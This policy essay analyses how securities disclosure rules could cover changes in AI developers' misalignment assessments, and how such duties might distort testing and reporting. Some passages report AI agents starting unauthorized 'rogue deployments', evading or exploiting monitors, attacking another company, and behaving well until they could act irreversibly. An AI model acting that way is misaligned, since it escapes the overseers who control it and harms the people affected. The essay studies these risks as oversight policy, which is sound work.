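Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a company can't pay everyone it has harmed, the victims generally can't collect the rest from its shareholders. A global catastrophe could cost the public far more than $1.75 trillion, the most that Anthropic's shareholders could lose between them at its first-day valuation.

Suppose new evidence makes a catastrophe costing $100 trillion 0.1 percentage points likelier. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

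If $\Delta p$ is the rise in probability, $H$ is the total harm and $V$ is the value of the company, the rise in each group's expected loss, in billions of dollars, is:

$$\text{public} = \Delta p \times H = 0.001 \times 100{,}000 = 100$$

$$\text{shareholders} \leq \Delta p \times \min(H, V) = 0.001 \times 1{,}750 = 1.75$$

The public's expected loss rises by $100 billion and the shareholders' by at most $1.75 billion, or about 10 cents on a $97 share. The shareholders' figure is a maximum because the company might survive the catastrophe or never have to pay for it. This maximum depends on the share price. On December 4 the shares stood about 45% above the offering price, which would raise the maximum to about $2.2 billion (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, for the share price). Including lenders would barely change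 it, since Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt when it went public (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*).

The mismatch appears only when the harm costs more than the company is worth. The table varies the cost of the disaster while holding the 0.1-point rise and the first-day valuation fixed.

| Cost of the disaster | Rise in the public's expected loss | Maximum rise in shareholders' expected loss |
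|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1.75 billion |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1.75 billion |

If a company had to pay for all the damage, its shareholders would bear the full cost of the two smaller disasters. Once the damage passed $1.75 trillion, they could lose no more. If a developer then raised its estimate of a disaster's cost from $10 trillion to $100 trillion, the change would not matter to an investor who cared only about the shares.

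Better information might not make investors more cautious. Strauss and colleagues expect disclosure to discipline AI companies because investors will charge more to fund those that manage risk badly. But suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion could add 1% to its value, or $17.5 billion, by releasing a model before finishing its alignment tests. Suppose also that the early release made the $100 trillion catastrophe 0.1 percentage points more likely. Shareholders who knew this would still gain at least $15.75 billion on average, so they might reasonably buy more shares.

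An investor whose pension is in an index fund has good reason to worry about a disaster that would ruin hundreds of other companies. Selling Anthropic's shares wouldn't protect the rest of the fund, but voting against a reckless board might. The materiality test originally concerned a shareholder vote, so this argument is probably the best way to fit public harm into it. However, courts have usually assumed an investor who cares about the value of one company, and it is unclear how they would respond.

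A risk that affects all AI developers equally is also of little interest to investors when they compare companies with their competitors, which is much of their work. If tests across the industry can't detect some kind of misalignment, discovering this might cut the value of every AI company by 2% and give investors no reason to prefer one to another. The discovery could still be material, because some people are choosing between AI shares and government bonds.

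### How much AI harm appears in filings

Securities filings do mention harms to outsiders when those harms also threaten the company. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) measured how often. They collected 9,001 incidents of AI-related harm from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The models' labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

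For each incident, the researchers checked whether the risk factors then in force mentioned that type of risk, and whether the company disclosed it in its next regular report or reported the incident in a current report. They could do this only for the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
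| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not warn investors about that kind of harm in its filings before or after the incident.

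Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which a system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They did so for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and the concentration of power. The share of system failures whose risk type was missing from filings fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For social system harms, that share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since.

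Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm mainly when someone can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, but nobody in particular owns the public's supply of reliable information. This explanation is plausible, and the gap in disclosure between the two kinds of harm persists within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft individually. But the researchers observed disclosures, not costs, so they can't rule out that companies failed to disclose some harms that were expensive to them.

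Incidents rarely led companies to change what they told investors. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led to a revised risk factor that referred to the incident's technology, product or harm, and companies themselves reported only 33. Companies began to disclose a new type of AI risk on 972 occasions. Only 6% of these came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Of all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies seem to revise their AI risk factors when everyone is talking about AI, and much less often because of their own experience. A rule on changed assessments would have to get them to revise their disclosures in response to their own experience.

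The 2% figure depends on how finely one divides the risks. When the researchers replaced the 24 types with seven broader groups, the share of social system harms missing from filings dropped from 98% to 58%, because a warning about a chatbot's false answers then counted as covering damage to the news. The overall share missing fell from 50% to 42%, and to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counted. The matching was also generous, since nearly half of a sample of matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. The databases depend on press coverage, so they probably miss harms that journalists don't notice.

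A more basic limit is that the 67% does not measure misalignment, in which models depart from what their developers intend, because the study's system failures are security weaknesses, false information and lack of robustness. The study also starts from incidents, but a developer can revise an assessment because of a test result that harmed nobody.

An earlier study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed US technology companies, and found mostly legal and competitive risks. No company mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. The sample included Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google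 DeepMind had published a framework for handling such capabilities in May 2024.

The sample of fifty companies is small, and the reports are nearly two years old. By the third quarter of 2026, 45% of the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues followed disclosed a risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons, compared with one company at the end of 2022. Anthropic's prospectus even listed human extinction as a risk. So investor disclosure can include dangerous capabilities, but most of the companies in the sample left them out until the subject became common elsewhere.

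### Whether harm comes back to the company

Defenders of the investor standard reply that companies eventually pay for the harm they do, through fines, lawsuits and lost sales. They argue that an investor who thinks ahead should therefore care about other people's losses now, so the law doesn't need a separate test for them.

This works reasonably well for ordinary harms. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after its 2023 accident. Allmendinger and colleagues give both examples and note that the pressure came from courts, regulators and the press, not from the companies' disclosures. That doesn't weaken the reply much, because investors could have anticipated the pressure.

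Harm comes back in this way only if somebody can show that the company caused it and can make the company pay. The company must also have enough money, and there must be time for the claim to go through. A catastrophe that kills a large part of the population, or leaves people unable to regain control of AI systems, might meet none of these conditions. The victims might be dead and the courts closed. Even if the victims were alive and the courts open, a company worth $1.75 trillion could pay at most 1.75% of a $100 trillion loss. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it might cause, and the threat of a lawsuit gives such a company too little reason to be careful.

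Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* includes a mock risk factor warning that the company's products might cause the collapse of civilisation. Such a warning could be accurate and still be of little use to investors pricing a share.

One could still reply that a misaligned model would probably do some limited damage before it caused a catastrophe, and that the company would have to pay for that damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and California sued within four months, which partly supports this reply. But the reply assumes that the damage grows gradually. A model that behaved well until it could do something irreversible would give investors no earlier lawsuits to learn from.

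Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could make more harms financially important by fining companies for them. Existing fines look too small to do this for the largest developers. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026) and is raising money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). If its annual turnover were $50 billion, the EU AI Act's maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion, or 0.12% of that valuation. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be negligible.

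Larger fines would help with moderate harms. For the worst harms, a regulator would have to penalise the company for taking the risk, because nobody could collect an adequate fine after the harm had happened.

### Double materiality

European sustainability law instead applies the principle of double materiality, which requires a company to disclose both what affects its finances and how it affects other people, even if the effects on others never cost it anything. In the $100 trillion example, a court might well consider the financial effect immaterial because it is at most 0.1% of the company's value, but the company would struggle to argue that a $100 billion rise in the public's expected loss is unimportant.

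No company yet has to apply the principle to misalignment in quite this way. The European reporting standards cover ten topics, including climate change, workers and consumers, but Allmendinger and colleagues point out that none is specifically about AI. A developer could perhaps report the risk as an effect on consumers or communities, but it would do so in an annual sustainability report, which is slower than the risk reports Anthropic already publishes.

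Critics of double materiality worry about accountability. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2002 that managers who must serve several goals have no clear goal, so nobody can judge their performance. He accepted that a company can harm others by maximising its value, but thought the government should correct this. His objection applies more to what managers should aim for than to what they should publish, since a company can pursue profit and still be required to report how dangerous its models are.

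Another objection is that securities law should protect investors and leave protecting everyone else to AI law. SEC commissioners have made a similar argument against AI-specific disclosures. The objection would be more convincing if AI law gave the public the information, but under Europe's rules most of it goes to regulators.

The practical criticisms seem harder to answer. A company decides for itself which of its effects on other people are important, and it has an interest in finding few. A working paper on European reports, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that companies were less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or consumers. If that pattern carried over to AI, double materiality would still miss some of the most widely shared harms. Critics also complained that compliance was too expensive, and in December 2025 EU lawmakers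 agreed to exempt most of the companies that the reporting rules would have covered.

In one narrow area, the United States has used securities filings to protect people other than investors. Since 2010, mine operators that report to the SEC have had to include their safety records in their filings, whether or not investors would consider those records material. Injuries at US mines fell afterwards, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. The precedent is encouraging, although AI developers, unlike mines, have no government inspectors to record the facts.

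In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes something similar for AI, a second prospectus called a Public Risk Statement that would cover how a company's products could harm people other than its shareholders. Chakravorti compared Anthropic's filing with a register of 103 AI risks compiled with the charity Oxfam. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. A Public Risk Statement would describe, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. That information would also help in judging misalignment, since human checks are among the safeguards meant to catch it.

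Some of the examples are a poor fit for a single company's filing. In one, a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged a person in the Netherlands, and Anthropic could fairly reply that it had nothing to do with the case. A document that a company published only when it sold shares would also go out of date as quickly as any risk report, so it would need its own rule on updates.

Anthropic already has a legal reason to publish something of this kind. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) puts it. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires such a company to report at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more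 than results. The law is weak here because the company owes the report to its shareholders rather than to the people a model might harm, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance.

### Developers outside the system

Even a perfect disclosure standard would do little for companies that don't have to file. The position of several leading developers in early December 2026 was:

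| Developer | Status | Main source of investor information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 | Its own filings |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Alphabet's filings |
| Meta | Listed | Its own filings |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | SpaceX's filings |
| OpenAI | Private, with a listing expected in the first half of 2027 | Private documents and press reports |
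| DeepSeek | Chinese, apparently with no US-listed shares | No SEC filings |

OpenAI is the largest gap in investor disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues excluded it from their comparison because it files no public reports, but the incident databases link it to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company has confidentially filed a draft registration statement. The SEC's staff can read and comment on the draft, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish it until 15 days before marketing the shares. Until then, the public learns even OpenAI's revenue mainly from newspapers' unnamed sources.

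Private developers still have some duties under state AI laws and the ban on securities fraud, but no securities rule requires them to tell the public that their view of a risk has changed.

Strauss and colleagues want to reverse parts of the JOBS Act of 2012 so that the largest private companies have to report publicly. Before that law, a company generally had to register once it had 500 shareholders of record, and they point to Google and Facebook as companies that grew too big to stay private. The act raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income, and excluded employees who received shares as pay from the count. A fund that pools many people's money can count as one shareholder, so a company can raise billions of dollars and stay far below the limit.

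They made the proposal in October 2025, when Anthropic was private too. Reversing the changes would make it harder for a company such as OpenAI to delay listing indefinitely. But the rule would still depend on how many people own a company, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Even under the old limit, a developer owned by one very rich person or a single hedge fund would not be covered. A threshold based on computing power or revenue, such as California's, would match the risk better, although Strauss and colleagues are sceptical of technical thresholds.

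US law is harder to apply to foreign developers. A developer with no securities in the United States files nothing with the SEC. One that sells shares there can usually follow lighter rules for foreign companies, as can Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. Under those rules, a company files an annual report, and in between it mostly gives the SEC what it has already published under its home country's rules or sent to its shareholders. Form 8-K's list of events and its four-day deadline don't apply. Adding misalignment to that list would bind Anthropic but not Alibaba, even if both had shares trading in New York. State AI laws might apply to a foreign developer that offers its models to Americans, but they could be difficult to enforce against a company with no US staff or assets.

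An AI developer's losses can look immaterial when the developer is part of a large group. Suppose an AI business worth $50 billion loses half its value because its main model turns out to be unsafe. If the business were a separate company, its shareholders would lose 50%, which would clearly be material. If it were part of a group worth $2 trillion, the group's shareholders would lose 1.25%, and the group's lawyers could plausibly leave the loss out of its disclosures.

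Allmendinger and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their results at Amazon, whose filings had warned of the relevant type of risk in only 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple, whose filings had done so in 12 of 72. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Alphabet had warned of the risk in 44% of its incidents. AI is also becoming harder to separate from the rest of these businesses. If Google had to withdraw Gemini, its search engine and office software would suffer too, so a serious change in its view of the model might be material to Alphabet despite its size. A change in the assessment of xAI's models would probably have to be more serious to be material to SpaceX, which also launches rockets and runs a satellite network.

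A large owner has more money to compensate victims, as long as a court holds the whole group responsible and not just the subsidiary that built the model. But the group's size also makes it easier to treat a warning about that model as too minor to disclose.

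## How a disclosure duty could distort assessments

A company makes a "little r" restatement when it judges an error in old accounts too small for a non-reliance notice and corrects it in its next regular report. These corrections rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020, according to Paul Munter, who as the SEC's acting chief accountant warned companies in 2022 against biased judgments of materiality. Some of the rise may reflect fewer serious errors. But companies also have a reason to avoid a conclusion that would trigger a duty to disclose.

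An AI developer would have more freedom than an accountant to shape its assessments to avoid disclosure, because it chooses its own tests and decides what its ratings mean and when they are reviewed. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this, and US law has so far given developers little reason to. The evidence on how companies respond to disclosure duties comes mostly from accounting, cybersecurity and chemicals.

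### Testing less

A developer can avoid a changed assessment by not running the test that would change it. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite modeled this problem in 1985 with a seller that can test its product's quality. The seller may prefer not to test if it has to publish the result, but it will test if it can keep the result private, and buyers will then treat its silence as a bad sign.

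Suppose a test costs $c$ and has a probability $q$ of finding a problem. Finding the problem early saves the company $B$ in accidents and lawsuits, but publishing it costs $D$ in lost sales. The expected gain from testing is:

$$q(B - D) - c$$

Suppose a misalignment test costs \$2 million, finds a problem one time in ten and saves \$100 million when it does. A company that can keep the result secret gains \$8 million on average. If the company must publish any problem it finds, and publication costs it \$90 million, it loses \$1 million on average and would skip the test if it cared only about money. But developers also test their models to improve them and to reassure customers. Anthropic searched its records for incidents in July 2026 without any apparent legal duty to do so.

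The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but for decades they rarely had to look for such evidence. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 1997 that the law rewarded manufacturers for staying ignorant of their products' long-term dangers. This is hard to prove because nobody can count the tests that companies chose not to run. METR has conceded that disclosure rules for AI could discourage developers from discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*.

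The natural remedy is a duty to assess, with a penalty for failing to. In the example, an expected penalty of just over \$1 million would make testing worthwhile again. But if the regulator caught only one skipped test in ten, the fine would have to exceed \$10 million, ten times California's current maximum for a violation of SB 53.

A duty to assess also leaves largely open how hard the testers have to try. A regulator can check whether a developer ran a test for deception, but would find it much harder to check whether the testers used their best methods for making the model misbehave. A fixed list of tests would go out of date, as Anthropic's tests for automated research did when its models began to score too well on them.

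### Keeping conclusions out of writing

A researcher could tell a manager that an alignment test no longer looks reliable, and the manager could agree, without either of them writing it down. A disclosure deadline that runs from a formal conclusion would then never start.

Large technology companies have responded to legal risk in roughly this way before. In two antitrust cases, judges criticised Google for letting employees' internal chats disappear after 24 hours, even when the company had a duty to keep evidence. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. The cases did not concern AI safety, but they show what well-advised staff may do when they expect opposing lawyers to read their messages. In safety research, staff can more easily avoid writing down their interpretation of test results than the results themselves,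 because automated tests produce transcripts and scores anyway.

Securities law addresses this problem by requiring listed companies to have disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting important information to the people who decide what to disclose. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer have had to certify in each annual and quarterly report that they have evaluated these procedures. The certification can be wrong even if every other public statement is accurate, so the requirement is useful when a company has said little.

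In May 2019 a journalist told First American, a title insurance company, that a flaw in its software had exposed more than 800 million images of documents, some with Social Security numbers. Executives issued a public statement without knowing that the company's own security staff had found the flaw months earlier and failed to fix it on schedule. The SEC brought a case in 2021, and First American paid about \$488,000 to settle it. An AI developer could have the same problem if its testers had doubts that never reached the officers who approve its risk report.

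The SolarWinds decision shows the limits of this remedy. Judge Engelmayer dismissed the SEC's claim about disclosure controls because the company had a reasonable system for escalating incidents, and misjudging two of them did not prove that the system was defective. Executives can also truthfully certify that they were told of no problems if nobody reported any to them.

The evidence on whether certification matters to investors is mixed. In 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no noticeable effect on share prices, while Hsihui Chang and colleagues found that companies gained value when their executives certified. Neither result shows whether executives asked their staff better questions.

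A version for AI could require the certifying officer to ask the head of each testing team, at fixed intervals, whether they still stand by their part of the last published assessment. Their answers would create a dated record, but the question could become a routine form, and a team head who wanted to avoid trouble could answer vaguely. Stricter record-keeping duties have similar limits. By 2024 the SEC had fined more than 100 financial firms over \$2 billion in total, mostly because employees had discussed business in private messages that the firms didn't keep.

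### Ratings that seldom move

If a disclosure duty applies only when a rating changes, a developer can reduce the number of disclosures by using fewer, broader ratings. Suppose each rating covers a tenfold range of probabilities, such as 0.1% to 1%, and the current estimate is equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. If the estimate doubles, the chance that the rating changes is:

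$$\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30$$

About 70% of doublings would go unreported. A developer could also have to report a tiny increase just because it crossed a boundary.

A rating label may convey little. Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its misalignment rating to "low" but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Readers can also lose track of the labels. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is published the day after Anthropic's report, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the February rating was "very low".

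The reasons for a rating can also fail while the rating stays the same. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research, it agreed that the risk was "very low" but not that the report's evidence established this. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's agreement depended on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. With only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the rating.

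Fixed numerical definitions would make it harder for a company to keep the same label after its assessment has changed a lot. But a boundary with legal consequences also gives companies a reason to keep their estimates just below it. In 1997 David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev found that surprisingly few companies reported small losses and surprisingly many reported small profits. They estimated that 30–44% of companies that would have had a small loss adjusted their earnings to report a profit. Other researchers have argued that the way such studies select and scale the data produces some of this pattern. Even so, a safety estimate is much easier to adjust than a profit, because it depends more on judgment.

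A developer could instead publish its estimate as a range and explain every material change, including changes in confidence. The developer would then have no threshold to stay below, but it would have to decide which changes were material.

### Changing the threshold

The August report's table of contents lists changes to two of Anthropic's thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons, so the company did not hide the changes. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, such as when the tests behind it have become saturated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends that policymakers be able to revise thresholds and replace the measures behind them as the technology changes.

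But a developer that expects its next model to exceed the threshold can also avoid an awkward announcement by raising the threshold first, so that its stated assessment stays the same.

Accounting rules let companies change their methods under conditions that would suit AI thresholds quite well. A company that voluntarily changes an accounting principle must justify the new one as preferable, and usually has to recalculate earlier figures so that readers can compare years. A listed company also files a letter from its auditor about whether the change is preferable. In 2020 the SEC gave similar guidance on business measures such as the number of active users, advising companies that change how they calculate a measure to consider explaining the reasons and effects.

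Under this approach, Anthropic would have stated in August whether its current models had crossed the February threshold as well as the new one. This would show how much of the result came from the definition. The approach would work less well if the old tests no longer gave useful results. There is also no profession of AI auditors to judge whether a new threshold is preferable.

### Softer wording

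Lawyers reviewing a risk report have good reason to prefer general statements, which are harder to prove wrong. Research on securities filings suggests that companies often respond to disclosure rules by making such statements.

Studies cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies whose filings warned of cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. That link weakened after 2011, when SEC guidance led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. When nearly every company gives a warning, it no longer helps readers identify the companies in danger. Something similar may be happening with AI, which 72% of S&P 500 companies named as a material risk in their 2025 annual reports, up from 12% in 2023.

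Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in 2017 that annual reports had become longer, more repetitive and less specific over nearly two decades, and that new requirements, including the one on risk factors, accounted for much of the extra length. General wording also seems to protect companies legally. In 2021 Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to criticise risk factors that were long and full of standard language.

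Specific warnings still seem useful to readers. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found in 2016 that share prices reacted more strongly to risk factors that included names, places and numbers, and that such detail helped analysts judge a company's risk. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study that found smaller price reactions to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk, which suggests that investors had learned something from the warning. So the evidence doesn't support abandoning written disclosure, but it suggests that a rule should require specific facts rather than a discussion of risk.

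Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies gave investors less information after shareholders had sued them over their disclosures. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang studied the effect of state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Companies in those states then issued more forecasts and voluntary current reports, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had discouraged them from disclosing more.

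However, Joel Houston and colleagues found in 2019 that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when court rulings made investor lawsuits less likely to succeed, and more when rulings made them more likely to succeed. Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu found in 2005 that early disclosure did not provoke lawsuits and seemed to deter some.

One possible reason for the difference is that bad earnings become public within weeks anyway. A company that warns investors early can reduce the number who buy at too high a price and later sue. A developer's private doubts about a model may never become public, so it has less to gain by disclosing them early. If so, the studies that found a chilling effect are probably the better guide to misalignment assessments, although none of them examined anything similar.

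Outsiders cannot easily tell whether caution has already softened an AI developer's text. Anthropic's public sentence about the pace of its research was firmer than its private assessment, but Brinsa does not identify who chose the wording or why. Softening also leaves no visible gap, as a redaction would. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report contained no specific redactions in that section, although METR had drawn on evidence that the public could not see.

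### Employees who disagree

The staff who produced the evidence are the people most likely to notice that a published assessment no longer matches it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protections for whistleblowers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* also calls for much stronger protections, so that the public has some confidence that developers follow their policies for models used only internally.

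Employees do expose wrongdoing, though less often than you might expect. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had revealed about 17% of the cases that came out through someone outside management. Money seemed to encourage employees to come forward. Since 2010 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in larger cases.

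These protections suit clear violations better than scientific disagreements. A researcher who thinks that "very unlikely" should read "unlikely" may be right but have no evidence of fraud or of the specific and substantial danger that California's SB 53 refers to. Many employees also own shares in their company, and they could lose both money and a career in a small field by complaining publicly. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements with employees illegally discouraged them from contacting regulators.

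A company could let staff attach a short dissent to an assessment before the officers approve it. Outside reviewers would then see the disagreement without anyone having to accuse a colleague of misconduct. But staff may soften their dissent if they know the chief executive will read it.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can notice tests a developer didn't run and doubts the developer left out of its report, but only with enough access and freedom to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of such a review at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

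METR was unusually open about the compromises behind this report. Any company could have withdrawn without saying so publicly before it approved the release of its private information. METR objected to redactions only when it had a strong reason to, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.

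METR faced similar pressures in its later study of the pace of Anthropic's research. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague check that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

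Anthropic announced better terms in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that evaluators understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

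| Arrangement in 2026 | Evaluator's access | Company's control over publication | What the company can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial at four developers, February–March | Internal models, their raw reasoning and private company information | No approval of the public report, but a silent exit at an earlier stage | Any non-public information about itself |
| METR's misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | A veto | Any part of the review |
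| METR's study of Anthropic's research, November | Interviews and internal data, but no direct use of unreleased models | METR could share its main conclusions | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto | Categories defined in advance |
| OpenAI's agreements with four groups, November | Within an agreed scope | It can request a delay | Confidential information |

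Even under the October terms, Anthropic decides whether a finding falls into a redactable category, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also offered these terms voluntarily, and nothing in US law appears to stop it from withdrawing them. A financial auditor depends on its client too, but the law requires a listed company to have an audit.

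Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, added that evaluators need relevant expertise and methods that others can repeat. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on developers. A legal right of access would help more, since a company can still remove an evaluator that has its own funding.

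### What speed and openness cost

Even an honest report can do harm if it comes too soon. Anthropic's quick first search for cybersecurity incidents missed one, and its early explanation of the others was wrong. A developer can reduce the damage by marking conclusions as provisional and giving a date for the next update. But if the law protects provisional statements, lawyers will want to mark every conclusion as provisional, and the label will become boilerplate.

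Some accurate details are dangerous to disclose, because a description of how a model evaded its monitors might help a person, or a later model trained on public text, do the same. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

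Security researchers often give a software company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that publication made companies release fixes much sooner, so an indefinite delay could remove useful pressure. But nobody may know how to fix misalignment within 90 days. A rule could let the developer withhold the method while promptly announcing that its assessment had changed. It could also let an official approve a short delay, as Item 1.05 does for cyberattacks, in the rare cases when even that announcement would be dangerous.

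Trade secrets are a more common reason for holding back. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's November work was that the details could speed up competitors. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because faster competitors would leave everyone less time to prepare. But a company that wanted to hide bad news could give the same reason, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is the real one. Audra Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson found in 2016 that nearly 40% of companies going public redacted something from their filings, and that these companies sold their shares at a steeper discount. Investors seem to demand a lower price in return for accepting secrecy, but the other people a model could harm have no similar way to be compensated.

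#### Confidential filing

A developer could give a regulator the full evidence and the public a summary, much as it already would under Europe's Code of Practice. This would keep the details from attackers and competitors, and the developer might write more frankly. According to PulseAugur, METR has also suggested sharing information in tiers, with some going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

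Confidential filing works only if the regulator has the staff to understand what it receives and is willing to act on it. Bank examiners' findings, for example, are normally confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Depositors could not see the warnings, and the Fed knew about many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, so the example seems fair.

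A company would avoid the worst of these problems if it published the fact and direction of every material change but kept the sensitive evidence confidential. Outsiders would at least know there was something to ask about.

#### Protection for honest revisions

When a developer raises its risk rating, opposing lawyers can present the new rating as an admission that the old one was false, and ask the company for every email written in between. Courts have long rejected "fraud by hindsight", which Judge Friendly criticised in 1978, so a revision alone should not prove that anyone lied. But it may still be enough to start an expensive search for other evidence.

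A federal rule of evidence prevents people from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defective product, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Many courts don't extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair. A published reassessment looks more like an investigation than a repair, so the rule might not protect it.

There is some evidence that protection encourages people to come forward:

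- After Congress created the safe harbour for forecasts in 1995, technology and drug companies issued more of them, with no clear loss of accuracy, according to Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson.
- In the 1990s the EPA capped penalties for chemical companies that handed over old evidence of risk. They submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports that they had not given the agency before.
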